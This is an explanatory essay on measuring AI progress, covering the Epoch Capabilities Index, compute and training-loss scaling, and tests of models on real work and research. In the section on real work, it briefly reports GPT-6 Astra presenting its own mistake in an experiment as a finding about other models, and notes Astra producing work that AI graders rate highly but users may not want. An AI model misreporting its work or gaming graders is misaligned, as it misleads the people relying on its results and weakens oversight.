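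To test the method's reliability, they also generated benchmark results for imaginary models whose ability began improving twice as fast at a known date, added random noise and ran the whole procedure on the results. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if all the models had sped up.

The method also reported accelerations when the imaginary models improved at a constant pace. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration and a steady trend seem equally likely beforehand, and the method never misses a real acceleration, then a reported one raises the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

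### Whether the tests changed instead

False alarms of this kind come from chance, but Gregory Lewis, who doubts that any measure of AI has equal units, suggests there is also a systematic error. Around the time that reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these subjects, so part of the speed-up may come from the change in tests.

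A change in the mix of skills tested could make the index rise faster even if no skill is improving faster than before. For example, if models steadily gain more at reasoning than at other skills, the index will rise faster when new benchmarks give reasoning more weight.

The sharpness of the tests could have a similar effect. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 or later separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without the penalty that Ho and colleagues' method places on extreme values. Epoch's formula includes a slope for each benchmark to correct for such differences, but the correction may be incomplete. For example, ability might rise by 10 points a year while the old tests have a slope of 0.10 and the new ones 0.15. If the fit gets both slopes right, the index rises by 10 points a year throughout. If it gives the new tests a slope of only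 0.125, the index rises by 12 points a year on those tests, because the lower slope turns each gain in score into a larger estimated gain in ability.

Sharper tests are probably not the whole explanation. Even if the formula made no correction, tests 1.5 times as sharp would turn 6 points a year into 9, and tests twice as sharp would turn it into 12, but Epoch found 14. The gap between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is also hard to explain by sharper tests. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and scored 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model and trained to reason at length, came out 25 days later and scored 139.7. The supply of benchmarks can't have changed much in 25 days, so the reasoning training must have improved the scores, although the size of the gain still depends on which tests the index includes.

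Lewis's explanation also accounts for the pattern across Epoch's four measures. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it doesn't combine older tests with sharper new ones, and it showed no acceleration. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 separates models 30% to 40% less sharply than the later ones. METR's shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and progress seems to speed up at about the point where models move from the first to the second. If the three measures that did show acceleration all share this flaw, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

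Another explanation for WeirdML, from Epoch AI, is that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that companies have recently trained models for. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

Epoch's checks can't settle this disagreement because choosing different models, or using daily scores instead of releases, still relies on the scores Lewis objects to. The decisive test would be to run every record-setting model since 2023 on one large, fixed set of questions, ranging from very easy to very hard and covering subjects such as writing and vision as well as mathematics. If progress still sped up in 2024, the change in benchmarks could not be the cause. If the speed-up appeared only after researchers added the newer reasoning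 benchmarks, Lewis would be right.

An easier test would be to recalculate the ECI without the reasoning benchmarks published since 2024. That would leave few tests hard enough for the newest models, so it might not show much. Running more models from 2023 and early 2024 on WeirdML would also help, because it would extend the record before the suspected change.

Both explanations may be partly true. Epoch AI itself warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress could have accelerated in those subjects but not elsewhere. An index made up largely of such tests would then make a real but narrow speed-up look general.

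### Checking a forecast

Straight-line forecasts have already been too low once. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. They had deliberately chosen the worst moment for such a forecast, just before the first reasoning models. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, a line through the five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much further off, predicting 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The size of the error therefore depends on which early models are used to fit the line.

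Ho and colleagues more recently estimated growth of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units, or about 11 to 16 points. At that pace, scores would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 166 (163 to 170) in early November 2026. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a higher score, 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

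The table compares this result with what the other growth rates would have implied. The first three rows start from GPT-5's score, and the fourth uses the line Epoch AI fitted to models up to June 2026.

| Source of the growth rate | Points a year | Forecast for 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, whole period | 13.1 | 166 |
| Epoch AI's earlier fit, after April 2024 | 15 | 169 |
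| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 16.4 | 171 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models | 14.2 | 168 |
| Actual score of Claude Fable 5.2 | | 174 |

All four forecasts were too low. The interval of 163 to 170 is too narrow because it allows only for uncertainty about the slope, and individual models also scatter around any trend. Epoch's 90% prediction interval, which includes this scatter, runs from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at its upper edge, which is surprising but not extraordinary for a single result. Adding this model to Epoch's 13 reasoning models would raise their slope from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year.

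The conversion between scales could also introduce error, because the Rosetta Stone figure for GPT-5 is for its high reasoning setting, while Epoch AI originally set the medium setting at 150. But rescaling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. To raise the forecast to 174, the gap between the index's two anchors, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have to be about 0.58 units on the Rosetta Stone scale instead of 0.84, or almost a third smaller.

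Changes to the index are harder to rule out. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September their scores were 162.5 and 161.7, although neither model had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to the Bayesian method on 4 November, five days before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so that model's score of 174 comes from a different edition of the index than the September scores. If the switch had raised the top scores by two points, the comparable score would be 172, which would be well inside Epoch's prediction interval but still above Ho and colleagues' range.

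High ECI scores are also less precise when models are close to the maximum on the hardest tests. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A score of 50% there corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. The real index should be more precise because it combines many benchmarks, but fewer and fewer of them can separate the best models.

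Like Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of the trend line. It set the previous record of 169, which Epoch's trend doesn't reach until December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November. High scores from two companies make it less likely that one unusual model explains the departure from the trend, but a change in the index could still have raised all the top scores together.

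In March 2026, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median forecast of about 172, two points above Epoch's trend for the end of the year. The market gave the range from 170 to 175 the highest probability, 29%, and put about 38% on lower scores and 33% on higher ones.

The next few records will help show whether the pace has changed again. If the best models return to Epoch's trend line of 14 points a year, they will not pass 174 until about the middle of April 2027. A new record well before then, in the same edition of the index, would be evidence of a second acceleration.

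## Computing power and training loss as drivers of the trend

A trend is easier to extend into the future when its cause is known. For AI, the usual candidate is computing power. With computation as the main resource, Altman's logarithmic rule becomes

ability = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the amount of computation and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds. If C grows by the same factor g every year, ability rises by b × log₁₀(g) points a year. For example, if b is 10 and computation grows tenfold each year, ability rises by 10 points a year, while computation grows 100,000-fold in five years.

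C usually stands for effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A new method that reaches the old result with a third of the computation counts as tripling effective compute.

In *Three Observations*, Altman says that spending more on resources, mainly training computation, data and the computation a model uses while it answers, brings continuous and predictable gains. His evidence is the scaling laws, which he says are accurate over many orders of magnitude. But those laws best predict a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Inferring proportionally higher intelligence from lower loss requires a further assumption.

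Some supporters of the argument claim that IQ is roughly a logarithm of effective compute. A benchmark score plotted against that logarithm follows a symmetrical S-curve, as does a person's chance of answering a test question correctly when plotted against IQ. If the chance of a correct answer to a typical question rises from 10% to 90% over 50 IQ points, and a typical benchmark score rises by the same amount over a tenfold increase in effective compute, then a tenfold increase is worth 50 IQ points. But if the benchmark had a wider mix of easy and hard questions, the same rise might take a hundredfold increase, and each tenfold increase would be worth only 25 IQ points, with no change in the models.

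### Standard deviations per factor of ten

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of advanced AI, reaches a much lower figure by comparing models with people. Its essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) of ability within a profession, and also makes it possible to run three times as many copies of the model, each 1.25 times as fast. The essay puts "huge error bars" on the 1.2.

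The first piece of evidence comes from exams. Redwood Research converted the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into positions on a bell curve and took the difference. A model that moves from the 40th to the 83rd percentile, for example, gains 1.2 standard deviations (SD). GPT-4's lead was 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the law school test and 1.9 on AP calculus, for an average of 1.2. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so these results suggest a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

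Results were similar on the programming site Codeforces and the AIME mathematics exam, where o1 was about one SD better than its preview version and o3 was about one SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 took ten times as much computation as o1. Redwood Research considers a similar ratio plausible for o1 and its preview version.

A comparison with human brains gives a far higher estimate. People whose brains are one SD (12%) larger score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size amounts to about 20 such steps, or about 6 SD (20 × 0.3). Redwood Research gives this estimate less weight than results from actual models, partly because larger brains may come with other advantages.

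The yearly gain is the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute, multiplied by the number of such increases in a year. If the computation used in training grows fivefold each year and better algorithms make it six times as productive, effective compute grows 30-fold, or by about 1.5 factors of ten. At one SD per factor of ten, the best models would gain 1.5 SD a year, or about 22 IQ points, compared with Altman's 15. Redwood Research assumes that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or by 1.2 factors of ten. With its figure of 1.2 SD per factor, the yearly gain is 1.4 SD, or 21 points.

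| SD per factor of ten | Effective compute grows 10× a year | 15× | 30× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 SD a year | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Errors in the growth rate have a fairly small effect because the estimate uses the rate's logarithm. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of sixfold, the yearly total falls by only 0.3 factors of ten. An error in the SD per factor of ten, however, changes the answer by the same proportion.

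Some small-scale evidence for the sixfold figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. A 33-fold speed-up over roughly two years works out to between five and six times a year. But some of it came from making the code run faster, and tricks that help a tiny model may not help a large one.

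The fivefold annual growth in raw computation looks doubtful for at least one leading company. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Three years of fivefold annual growth would have multiplied that by 125, but most of these Claude models used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4. Either Anthropic's largest models are exceptions or most of its progress came from better methods.

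Researchers can't count algorithmic progress directly, as they can count operations, so they infer it from newer models doing better with the same computation. If test scores are the evidence that effective compute grew, that growth can't also be an independent explanation of the scores.

The SDs also come from different groups of people. One test is taken by law school applicants and Codeforces is used by keen programmers, while the IQ scale covers everyone, so one SD among programmers is not 15 IQ points. Redwood Research also doubts that its SDs work equally well at every level, and expects them to overestimate the speed of progress among the very best people. It thinks a tenfold increase at that level may be better described as a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from the 1,000th best engineer to the 50th. Above the human range, it finds that using rank predicts progress that is too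 slow.

### Chess and Moravec's forecast

Computer chess followed the logarithmic pattern for decades. MIT's Mac Hack, which entered human tournaments in 1967, reached a rating of about 1,500 on chess's Elo scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. If Deep Blue was roughly as strong as Kasparov, chess machines had gained 1,300 points in 30 years, or about 43 a year, while computing power grew exponentially.

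The way chess programs look ahead through possible moves helps explain this. Looking ahead one more move by either player takes about six times as much computation. Around 1980 the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of his machine Belle play each other and found that each extra move of depth added very roughly 200 points, with smaller gains at greater depths. If hardware doubles in power every two years, a sixfold increase takes about 5.2 years, which gives 39 points a year. The close match with 43 is partly luck, because programmers also improved the software and Deep Blue had specially built chips.

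Chess therefore supports the idea that exponentially growing inputs can produce steady gains for a long time. But chess is a single skill with fixed rules, and the gain per tenfold increase in computing power doesn't carry over even to similar games. In Go, the rating of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2,400 to about 4,000 between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Redwood Research calculates that this was a gain of nearly 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power, though it thinks comparing points within one run exaggerates the pace.

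The roboticist Hans Moravec applied a similar argument to intelligence as a whole. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a machine would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He extended the hardware trend and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware arrived on time or early, as Japan's Earth Simulator passed 35 trillion operations a second in 2002 and graphics cards costing under $1,000 passed 10 trillion in the 2010s. But although supercomputers had exceeded his estimate for the brain by 2010, no computer could hold an ordinary conversation that year.

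Moravec was right about the trend in hardware, but researchers did not yet know how to turn that much computation into general ability. They eventually learned how, using methods that depend on enormous amounts of computation, but the delay makes the hardware curve a poor guide to dates. The effective-compute argument is meant to correct for this by counting progress in algorithms as well, but that progress is much harder to forecast than the speed of chips.

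### What training loss measures

Developers can measure progress without benchmarks by using a model's pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

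In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

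OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the article, sees loss as the main driver of new abilities. He expects more of them at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and he says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss is therefore more useful for ranking models built in the same way than for determining what any of them can do.

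Training loss can also miss very large improvements. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports them.

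| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a safety limit based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

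GPT-4.5 still scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, so better prediction probably helped, though less than reinforcement learning did in the same period.

Equal falls in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in intelligence. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows its value. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, and 71% if it is 0.7. Pachocki accepts that progress in loss will appear to slow near the floor, but argues that smaller falls will then correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may be right, but then a chart of loss over time can't show whether intelligence is rising steadily.

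### The fall in loss in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

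Scaling laws suggest instead that steady growth in effective compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same share of the avoidable loss, which is the part above a fixed floor. If the floor is 0.5 and the share is 20%, three tenfold increases would lower a loss of 0.91 to 0.83, then 0.76, then 0.71, with the drops shrinking from 0.08 to 0.05. Unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining must have grown much faster in 2026 than before.

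Part of the reason may be that the earlier years were unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than the earlier or later rate. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, or about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate and about a quarter of the later one.

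Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies use different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Pachocki's explanation is similar to gw's, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

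A measurement error could also have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were, and the curve would look too flat after GPT-4. This could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it couldn't produce the recent fall unless the tokens changed again.

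If better prediction drives general ability, a sudden fall in loss should show up in benchmark scores. According to Techkoll, a METR research note of 5 December reports no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens to reason through an answer. Before 2026, OpenAI's models could improve in that way while their loss hardly changed. In 2026, more of the improvement may have come from pretraining, and the overall pace of progress may have changed less than the contribution from either source.

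That would make the steady rise in index scores since 2024 the sum of two uneven processes. The explanation is plausible, but METR describes its note as unfinished, and the ECI may be too imprecise to show a break that began only months ago.

### Money, power and data

The logarithmic argument gives a straight line only if effective compute keeps multiplying. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and wants to increase computation fivefold each year, while chips deliver 41% more computation per dollar each year, the pace of Moore's law. Its spending must then grow about 3.5-fold a year. The run would cost about $45 billion after three years and $2 trillion after six. Electricity use would grow at the same rate as spending if the energy efficiency of chips also improved by 41% a year.

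Once spending stopped growing, computation would grow by only 41% a year, or 0.15 factors of ten instead of 0.7. If algorithms still improved sixfold a year, their combined growth would fall from about 1.5 to 0.9 factors of ten, and the yearly gain would shrink by more than a third. It would probably shrink further, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

Training data could also run short. Under the standard recipe, ten times as much computation needs about three times as much training text. Fivefold annual growth in computation would therefore require 2.2 times as much text each year and 56 times as much after five years. People don't write that fast, so companies would have to generate their own material or rely more on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

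Forecasts of such a slowdown have been premature once before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines from late 2024 declaring scaling dead, which the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 then seemed to confirm. The fall in OpenAI's training loss in 2026 shows that pretraining could still produce large improvements.

Companies may also slow down on purpose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic later moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check either date. Even if the delay is real, six weeks at 14 ECI points a year amounts to only 1.6 points,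 less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. Only a much longer pause, or repeated ones, would visibly change the trend.

### A one-time gain or a feedback loop

Reinforcement learning may have supplied a one-time burst of progress that took little extra computation. If it starts out using 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Companies could therefore scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first, but each tenfold increase after those would require nearly ten times as much total computation. It is hard to say how much of the past gain this explains because, as Epoch AI notes, models also began to reason at length and use more computation per answer within the same few months.

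AI systems that do AI research could make the trend steeper. Redwood Research's median guess is that a company would gain six factors of ten in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automated its research. At 1.2 SD per factor of ten, that would be a rise of 7.2 SD in one year, compared with about 1.4 SD at the normal pace. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

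Early measurements found that AI had modest research ability. METR let six models try to improve the NanoGPT record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster respectively, while human contributors achieve 1% for roughly $2,500 of labour. But the models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, and stronger models have come out since. Pachocki reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

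METR later investigated Anthropic from the inside and found a much larger effect. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate relies partly on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz concedes that results from the public models alone could also reflect a single jump without a lasting change of pace.

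The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up a second time. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's faster progress is weak evidence of AI doing research.

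The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If reinforcement learning is responsible, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly their new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, or rise more slowly as the easiest gains run out. If models doing AI research are responsible, the rate should keep increasing as they get better at it.

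## Scores compared with results in real work and research

People care about scores mostly because they expect a model with a higher score to get more done. But two models with the same score may not be equally useful, and even if scores rise by 14 points every year, the gains in real work may be small one year and huge the next.

### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch AI tested the leading models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the background information and use the tools themselves. Epoch checked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average across five categories of task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch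 could hand the task over to the model.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) published results for six models, including the successors of those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart in these results, though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

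| Company | October 2026 | November 2026 | Approximate gain on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% | 7 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | 5 points |

The 7 in the table is an estimate, based on the assumption that Fable 5.1 is still two points behind GPT-6 Astra, as Lee reported for an earlier edition of the index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If Epoch kept its tasks and requirements the same in both months, one gain on the index came with a large improvement at Epoch's work, while a similar gain came with no improvement.

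The sample is small, though. With five equally weighted categories, a model that did 40 points better in two and no better in the rest would lead by 16 points on average. All the tasks also come from one research organisation, and its standards for a good chart partly reflect its house style. The study is good evidence that models tied on the index may not perform equally well for a particular employer, but it only weakly supports the claim that Claude is the better worker in general.

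How Epoch maintains the task set also partly explains why no model met the standard on any task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once a model has mastered them, the remaining tasks will mostly be those that none can do well. If the five categories average 65%, counting the dropped task as a sixth at 100% would raise the average to 71%.

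A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI can do about two thirds of the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone using such work has to notice the mistake, which may take nearly as much expertise as running the experiment.

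### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has results over a longer period. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and count the projects on which the agent did at least as well. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the later top scores as 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, so the best result rose from 6 to 38 projects in a set of 240.

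Over roughly the same period, the best score on Epoch's index rose from about 150 to 162.5. Under the S-curve behind the index, a gain of about 12 points can correspond to a sixfold rise in completed projects. The odds of success rose 7.3-fold, from 1:39 to about 1:5.3. Over 12.2 index points, that gives a slope of ln(7.3) ÷ 12.2, or 0.163, which is between the slopes for the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The table starts at 2.5% and applies this slope to a gain of 14 index points a year.

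| Year | Total gain on the index | Projects completed | Percentage points added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% | |
| 1 | 14 | 20% | 18 |
| 2 | 28 | 71% | 51 |
| 3 | 42 | 96% | 25 |

If the index rises by the same amount two years in a row, the second rise adds almost three times as many completed projects as the first. This calculation is an illustration and would make a poor forecast, because its slope comes from only two points. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out a project, so part of the rise didn't come from the models themselves. GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of projects, although its Pro version was within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch's index.

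GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, which hundreds of experts helped make realistic. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark appeared, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores can exceed what models achieve in real work because many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test.

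Tests of professional work also disagree about which model is best. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 in OpenAI's own results, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also rank Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. Lee found a similar split in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 170 on a version of Epoch's index limited to mathematics but 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

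How the work is graded may matter as well as the mix of tasks. Mowshowitz finds Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader rates highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Epoch graded by hand, so if the tests that favour Astra rely on AI graders, that could explain part of the disagreement.

### What programmers produce

Software firms were early and heavy users of AI, so researchers can follow its effects from writing code to the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. But developers under such an order have a reason to split one large change into two, so the count may overstate the extra work.

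Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. More new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but total use didn't grow to match, according to the account of the study in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

A bottleneck could produce the gap between activity and releases. If coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases grows by a factor of

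1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

A 180% increase in coding activity means k = 2.8. With s at 36%, releases rise by 30%, as in the study. Making coding ten times as fast would raise them by 48%, and making it instantaneous would raise them by only 56%. The 36% was chosen to fit the two results, and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. But the calculation shows how a steady improvement in one skill can add less and less to output until AI also takes over some of the remaining work, such as deciding what to build and testing it.

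Other studies have found effects in opposite directions. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a 2023 experiment in which programmers finished a task faster with an AI assistant, and a 2025 trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on code they knew well. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that open-source projects recorded fewer commits (saved changes to the code) after they adopted coding agents. The drop may mean less work or larger commits. Gregory Lewis notes that while METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to five, its estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from 20% slower to perhaps 20% faster.

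Code that passes automatic tests can also be wrong, so a count of finished programs may include faulty ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found a physically invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests.

### Forecasting against professionals

For more than a year, Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has given the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes as a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year before that.

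If these points are on Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points would mean 50.13% instead of 50%.

Forecasting is one of the better checks on whether benchmark gains carry over to the real world, and between spring 2025 and spring 2026 they clearly did. Nobody knows the answers when the bots make their forecasts, so the answers can't have leaked into the training data. The forecasts are also scored against what happens, which removes the problem of biased graders.

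The gap between the bots and the professional forecasters almost vanished within a year and then barely moved, although the best index scores kept rising. Progress in forecasting may have slowed, or the bots may have come close to the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information. The scale measures only the difference between the two teams, so it's also possible that both improved while the gap stayed about the same.

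### How gradual gains produce sudden breakthroughs

Research results can change even faster. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had guided the approach and found the proof with Claude. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, adds that proofs of other results kept coming and that Google had joined in. In the months before the Riemann proof, the best index scores had risen by only a few points.

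A gradual gain in ability can have such an effect because a proof either works or doesn't. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a model has the same chance, p, of getting each one right. The chance of a complete proof is then p⁵⁰.

| Chance per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
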